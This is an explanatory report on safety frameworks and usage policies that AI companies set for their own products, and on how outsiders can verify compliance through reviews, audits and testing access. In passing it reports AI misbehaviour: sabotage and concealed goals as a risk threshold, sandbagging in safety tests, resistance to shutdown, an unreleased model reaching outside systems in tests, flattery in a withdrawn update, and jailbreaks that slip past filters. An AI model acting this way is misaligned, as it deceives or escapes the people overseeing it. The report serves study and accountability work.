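# Safety standards AI companies set for their own products, and how outsiders can check them

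## What these standards are and what it means to verify them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write safety standards for their own products. Here, a safety standard is any document in which a company sets requirements for its AI products before or after release: which tests a model must pass, who may approve it, and which protections must stay in place once people are using it. The model is the trained program that produces the answers, and the product is the model together with the software, filters and instructions the company adds to it. No universal rule fixes how much risk is acceptable, so each developer sets its own level, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes.

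The company that writes a standard usually also applies it and reports on the results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a company's safety policy and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, rival developers, and the company's own directors and much of its staff. Verification is an attempt to narrow that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

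### The documents

Researchers have studied frontier safety frameworks more than any other kind of standard. These frameworks cover the most serious risks from a company's most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Alaga and colleagues find that a typical framework has four parts. The company identifies how its models could lead to catastrophe, describes the tests it will run, sets out the safeguards required at each level of ability, and explains how it will hold itself to the document. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter, a limit on access or monitoring. Capability thresholds link the tests to the safeguards. Each threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Companies use different titles for these documents: OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind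 a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a Responsible Scaling Policy.

Many of the harms that ordinary users encounter fall outside these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and refers other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and it can change quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the rules to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. A usage policy primarily binds users, and it becomes a standard for the company only to the extent that the company promises to enforce it.

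Some companies also publish a description of how a model should behave, such as what it should refuse or whose instructions should prevail. Anthropic publishes a Constitution and plans to search its own development logs for training methods or data that are inconsistent with it. These documents state an intention, so if a model departs from one, the company may have broken a promise, or its training may have failed to produce the behaviour it wanted.

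System cards and risk reports, by contrast, record what a company did and found. A system card (or "model card", an older name for much the same thing) is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically, whether or not a release is due, and covers the overall risk of a company's models. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each must cover all models deployed (made available for use) publicly, as well as those deployed only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), say risk reports improve on system cards by adding an assessment of overall risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case about misaligned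 models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of ways the case could be wrong.

A company's report on its safety practices can also commit it to those practices. When a risk report describes a safeguard as being in place, Anthropic promises either to keep its later practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy departures. A company may also have more than one framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so someone who checks the company against only one document may miss a promise it made in the other.

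### How the standards spread

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made an early round of public promises, announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments. These include red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find weaknesses, and publishing a report with each significant release. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the text names nobody to check whether the companies keep them. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

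On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Williams and Freund identify as the first framework of its kind. It matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds in a way that would let people assess whether they had been breached. The wording on outside checking was much looser, and companies were to explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks.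 Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

By then legislators were also calling for such frameworks. METR quotes a California statute, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a European code of practice with similar demands. Five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades and compares AI companies, found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority for decisions. The frameworks also kept changing. Anthropic's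 third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause, and four more revisions followed by 8 July. In early December 2026 Anthropic still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current. Anyone checking a particular release therefore needs the version that was in force on the day of that release.

Interest in outside checks grew over the same months. Brundage and colleagues published their proposal for audits in January 2026. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described a series of plans from industry, state legislatures, Congress and the executive branch. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord from the same month.

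### Four questions

Someone who asks whether a company keeps its safety standard may be asking whether the company published a standard, whether it followed the steps it promised, whether the safeguards work, or whether the product is safe.

An invented example shows that a company can publish a safety standard and follow its steps while its safeguard fails. Larkfield, an imaginary company, sells a chatbot. Its published standard says that before each release, two outside chemists must spend ten days trying to extract instructions for making nerve agents, a filter must block all such requests, and the head of safety must sign the release form. Larkfield's records show that the chemists worked their ten days and the head of safety signed. The chemists, who wrote in English, found nothing wrong, but a month after release a student discovers that the filter lets the same requests through in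 Welsh. This still doesn't settle whether the chatbot is safe, or whether it is safer than a competitor's product with no published standard. The model may know too little chemistry to help anyone make nerve agents, in which case the hole in the filter does no harm. The chatbot may also advise people to stop taking their heart medicine, a danger that Larkfield's standard doesn't cover.

Outsiders can usually tell whether a company has published a standard, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published texts, includes some unclear cases among the Seoul signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without issuing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether either company had kept the Seoul promise depends on how strictly one reads it.

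Judging the quality of a published text takes more work, and it still doesn't show whether the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores. Results like these help readers compare companies' promises. The rubric of Alaga and colleagues also covers how hard the commitments are to meet and whether the people who implement them have the power to do so, but an outside grader can only predict the answers.

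Procedural compliance means that a company took the steps it promised. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Anthropic has committed to a yearly outside compliance review, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Larkfield would pass such a review even with the Welsh hole unfixed. Another problem with checking only compliance is that modest promises are easy to keep. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. Confirming that claim would be of little use, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own.

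### Kinds of check

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation broadly, as a measurement or analysis of some property of a model, a product or the organisation behind it. Examples include testing a model with a set of biology questions and holding a contest to defeat its filters. The company can run an evaluation itself, but the other checks require a third party, meaning a person or body outside the company and not under its control.

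In an external review, a third party publishes an opinion on the company's own safety report. Anthropic, for example, plans to give reviewers a version of its risk report with little material removed and ask them to comment publicly on its reasoning and on what it withheld. Such a reviewer starts from the company's account, while in an audit a third party must check the evidence behind that account against stated criteria and give an opinion on whether the evidence meets them.

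The terms "review" and "audit" have no settled meaning. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against voluntary standards, and associate "audit" with legal duties, more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" even when the criteria are the company's own policies, provided the auditor has deep access to non-public information. The label on a published opinion is therefore a poor guide to its worth, and the criteria and evidence are more informative. The scope of the check matters as much. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have defined them too narrowly to change employers' behavior much.

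Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a given standard. Several of the 2026 proposals would create independent verification organisations to certify AI models. Companies' existing certificates tend to be narrower. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic has a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It is evidence of how the company protects its systems and data, but not of what its chatbot will say to users. Certificates for AI also go out of date quickly, because a company may change the model, the software around it or the filters at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

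### Kinds of access

How much outsiders can verify depends on what the company lets them see. Anyone can use public documents, such as frameworks, system cards, blog posts, and legal filings, to check whether a standard exists and sometimes to find contradictions between them. But according to Brundage and colleagues, these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

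With black-box access, a tester sees only a model's answers, as an ordinary user does. Most third-party evaluations today rely on this kind of access. It can reveal flaws in a safeguard but can't rule them out, because the next attempt to bypass the safeguard might succeed even after a thousand failures. With gray-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as its intermediate reasoning. With white-box access, the tester can examine everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Testers may also ask for a version with most safeguards removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

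This technical access doesn't show who approved a release. A checker also needs internal records, such as approval emails, decision logs, board minutes and incident reports. These are the natural evidence of whether a company followed its own steps, but their weakness is that the company supplies them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing.

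Staff interviews can fill some of the gaps, since employees know how a procedure runs in practice. Homewood and colleagues cite research on audits in which employees told a reviewer about problems they had not raised with senior management, though they warn that people may censor themselves. At Larkfield, the signed form proves that the head of safety approved the release, but only she or someone who was in the room could tell a checker that she had twenty minutes to read the file.

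## What the standards for the gravest risks require

Anyone who checks a release against a frontier safety framework needs to know which abilities require which protections, and what the company must do if a protection isn't ready. The leading companies worry about much the same dangers, but they differ more on what to do when a protection isn't ready. Some promise to stop, while others promise to explain why they went ahead.

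### Anthropic: thresholds, plans and recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy centers on a three-column table. The left column lists four capability thresholds, and the middle column gives what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of its competitors. The right column gives what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Readers can tell whether a demanding sentence is a plan or a recommendation by checking which column it comes from.

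A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

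For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters, access limits, testing and security measures. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers proposals for detecting such threats early. The industry-wide recommendation for new weapons goes much further, calling for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, and probably for security at about level four on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

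Another threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue a goal and conceal it well enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic mostly plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains. It recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that the models won't carry out such sabotage.

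The standards in the right column all call for strong arguments, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for models that didn't exist yet. It concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### The threshold for automated research

The remaining threshold covers AI that can automate research and development, starting with research on AI itself. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

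Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which at double speed would take only one year. The speed-up must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

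The definition counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has measured. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

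An outside reviewer, METR, thought the change may have come earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR had access to extensive data that ordinary readers of the Risk Report cannot see.

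Meeting this threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include researching extreme forms of security, systematically testing its models' behaviour, and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious conduct. Anthropic calls this last measure "eyes on everything". When it updated its goals on 19 October, the target date for the records was 1 January 2027. Three weeks later, before they were due, it announced that it had met the threshold.

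### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic sets out its plans as dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It does not treat them as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken goals simply because it missed them. The October list includes a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also wants a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attempts to misuse its products with little or no human involvement.

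Anthropic has met some goals early and abandoned others. One early success was an automated tool for finding jailbreaks, or ways to get past a model's safeguards. The company compared the tool with its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of filter, the tool beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months.

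*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also shows how much discretion Anthropic has in grading itself. The company moved the deadline for a prototype of a highly secure research environment from May to September 2026 to free resources for other security work. It then said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. In October, 18 days after the target date, it retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their Constitution. It had met much of that goal, but had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended.

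Readers can look in Anthropic's Risk Report for any admission that a safeguard falls short. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. Where relevant, it must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendation to the industry. It must then say whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

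A report may describe the company's position as of up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

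OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk has no figures and gives larger examples, such as threats to human existence.

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021. These conditions exclude many harms that build up slowly or that older technology already made possible.

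Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

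In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. It is rated Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

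A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it allows a new generation of models to be developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, though from a different baseline, so the same acceleration could meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

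OpenAI studies a second list of abilities that it does not yet track in the same way, including deliberate underperformance in safety tests, resistance to shutdown, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Its planned responses to these are less definite. If a model appears to hide its abilities, for example, OpenAI may change the test or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

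### The first Critical model

For all three categories, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had not yet written that standard.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later, the company said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework because it considered the original, largely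 written in 2023, obsolete for models that could hack on their own.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review a flagged action, while in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

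To confirm that OpenAI complied with the 2025 text, a checker would need to see a dated Critical standard and evidence that OpenAI halted development until the standard existed. Stronger protections alone don't satisfy the text. The August pause covered the largest planned training run, which is narrower than "further development".

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power.

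### OpenAI's other two documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The two can apply to different models because the new one depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. A checker who finds that a model falls outside the new framework still has to consult the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

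OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is the most recent account of daily practice. OpenAI divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse.

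According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has got online. For research tasks, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In August, eWeek reported that staff halt the process if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. The company said its continuous monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures protect against a model escaping or misbehaving before release, but do little to limit what a customer could get it to do afterwards.

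### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also has a more exploratory part on models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of the levels, the company prepares a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before the model's general release. For the AI research levels, DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

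Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 began with catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and Meta judged how much a model would help someone carry them out. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a scenario. If a model would help significantly without enabling the whole scenario, Meta promised to withhold the model until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

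Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, took a more numerical approach. Its deployment criterion required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Anyone with the same questions could test this, but a model that answered one dangerous request in 21 would pass.

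The table compares the main triggers. The entries for the last four companies refer to the 2025 texts.

| Framework | Risks covered | Trigger | Required safeguard | If the safeguard is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | One of four capability thresholds | The company's own plans, such as ASL-3 protections for known weapons | Anthropic must report the gap and explain its decision; no general duty to pause |
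| OpenAI, High | Biological and chemical, cyber, self-improvement | A significant increase in an existing danger | Security controls and, for weapons and cyber, safeguards against misuse | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same | A new kind of danger without precedent | Safeguards during development, to a standard still unwritten in 2025 | Halt further development until the standard exists |
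| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | A Critical Capability Level | A safety case that a governance body accepts | No general release |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario, or unique ability to enable it | Measures that reduce the risk to moderate | No release; at the top level, stop development |
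| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, autonomy | A high or critical risk rating | Measures that sufficiently reduce the risk | Pause development and deployment |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, loss of control | Test results above set limits | Fewer than one in 20 restricted requests answered | The model fails the criterion for deployment |

### Known biological weapons on release day

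Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that could help relative beginners with known biological weapons, so we can compare what each company requires of itself when it releases such a model.

The definitions differ slightly. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice enough help to create a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can meet the threshold even if other chatbots already give the same help. Anthropic sets no baseline year for known weapons, though it gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. Its threshold covers obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage.

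Suppose that each company has a model over its threshold and wants to release it to the public. At Anthropic, the following should be in place:

- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers;
- access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from those filters;
- red-teaming, a bug bounty and intelligence about attackers, to keep testing for jailbreaks;
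- security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

In October 2024, while still building the filters, Anthropic described how it expected them to work. One classifier would read the user's request. Another would score the answer as the model produced it, so it could intervene partway through. A slower layer would examine finished conversations, perhaps with a cheap model that passed suspicious cases to a stronger one. If someone found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers and test them against it. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so outsiders can use them to understand the protections but can't hold the company to each detail.

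The exemptions matter to anyone who tests the product, because a vetted biologist may receive an answer that the filters would block for an ordinary user. Such an answer wouldn't by itself show that the public safeguard had failed.

At OpenAI, a High model needs safeguards against misuse that meet the company's High standard before external release. Its security controls must also meet a High standard during development. The framework's appendix lists safeguards for each, but OpenAI labels them illustrative. The binding requirement is to reduce the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether that has been done, on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

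For this threshold, Anthropic names more of the protections, and OpenAI makes the clearer promise about release. If Anthropic's classifiers failed a week before launch, a checker could point to a specific plan the company hadn't met, but version 3.4 wouldn't automatically block the launch. A similar failure at OpenAI would block the launch if OpenAI itself judged that it left the risk insufficiently reduced.

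### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a general promise. In version 2.2, of May 2025, the company publicly committed itself to neither training nor releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic's tests couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it.

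If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company had promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. It could do this through temporary measures, without necessarily halting. The risk had to be acceptable regardless of what other companies were doing, but version 3.0 removed this condition.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

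Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had been slow to do so. It doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. RAND's top level of security, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" according to RAND's report. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

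Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In that case, Anthropic argued, a pause could leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

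Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise. The company had presented the policy as a commitment, and people may have relied on it when deciding whether to work there, buy from it or trust it. Competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when a company would prefer to continue, so it is of little use if the company can withdraw it once pausing looks expensive.

The policy's change log partly supports this complaint. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that the commitment added needless complexity. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't call for protection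 against such insiders. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider who relied on the original text would have seen several parts of it removed.

In Anthropic's defence, it always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly rather than secretly releasing a model in breach of its old promise. It had also put the ASL-3 safeguards in place while that promise applied, and reported that the cost was reasonable. Williams and Freund think that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

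The collective-action argument shows that a pause by one company could do harm, but whether it would depends on how far ahead the company is, how competitors respond, and how dangerous its own model is. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by promising delays in a few situations that depend on competitors, and Anthropic can still pause at any other time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

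The practical difference is clearest for automated research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For such models, Anthropic required at least enough security to prevent states from stealing the weights, and expected that it might need more. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold that replaced this one, it only recommended security of roughly that strength to the industry.

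## What the standards for everyday product harms require

Outside their frontier safety frameworks, companies spread their rules on self-harm, sexual content, children, emotional dependence, fraud and privacy across several documents, which are written for different readers and updated at different times. To find out how OpenAI says it will protect a 15-year-old user, for example, an outsider has to read its usage policies and Model Spec, a product announcement and some help pages.

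### Where the rules are

Usage policies are the easiest of these standards to find. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbids customers to use the company's products to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, to make non-consensual intimate content, or to commit fraud. Customers also may not collect or distribute people's private information without authorisation, or use a realistic image or voice of a person without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. A section on children bans sexualising anyone under 18, promoting unhealthy diets to minors, and underage sexual or violent roleplay.

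Nearly all these rules bind the customer. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for a crash diet and gets one, it is unclear who broke the rule on unhealthy diets. OpenAI makes only a few promises of its own in the policy, such as reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house, building safeguards suited to a user's age, and letting customers appeal. Outsiders can find the company's duties in the sentences that begin with "we".

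OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the top level, the root rules, in a conversation. OpenAI can vary the next level, for instance by a user's age, but outside developers and users can't. Below these come the developers' instructions, then the users', then guidelines that give way to context, such as avoiding swear words unless the user asks the model to play a pirate.

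According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't cover age checks, monitoring or enforcement. It is also partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something the Spec forbids, such as the flattery that led the company to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Some of the commitments concern the company's intentions, such as training its models to benefit users and not to increase revenue or unhelpful time spent in the app. This commitment bears directly on emotional dependence, but a tester who sees only the models' answers can't confirm that OpenAI keeps it.

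OpenAI also has a general safety page, which ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks changes to company policies, lists as "OpenAI Safety Standards". In May 2026, OpenAI wrote there that its Preparedness Framework sets "safety baselines that must be met" before release. ConductAtlas' *Preparedness Framework for Catastrophic Risk* notes that this passage gives no criteria or thresholds and describes no independent verification.

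Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on Claude's judgment. Anthropic explains its reasons and leaves Claude to apply them, except for a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on generating child sexual abuse material. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while helping that person find other support in their life.

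Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard gives instructions to staff instead. The June 2022 version, published a few months before ChatGPT appeared, requires product teams to complete an impact assessment and to refer certain sensitive uses for further review, such as those that could cause physical or psychological injury. Teams document for themselves how they will measure a system's performance and what results are acceptable. The standard therefore requires an assessment for a Microsoft chatbot but doesn't specify how the chatbot should answer a suicidal user.

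### A user under 18

OpenAI has the more detailed rules for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting the safety of users aged 13 to 17 first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The updated Model Spec also rules out first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. A tester can check the roleplay rule in one conversation, but encouraging dependence is much harder to recognise because it may take weeks and each message may look harmless.

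Other protections are built into the product. ChatGPT for Teens reduces sensitive content by default, reminds users to take breaks, and lets parents set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. These protections depend on OpenAI recognising that a user is a teenager. In December 2025 the company said it would apply the under-18 experience whenever it was unsure of someone's age. The August announcement covers users whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18 and those who "state their age is between 13 and 17".

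Testers for *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. If telling the chatbot counts as stating an age, OpenAI broke its promise in these tests, but it could reply that it meant the age people enter on the sign-up form.

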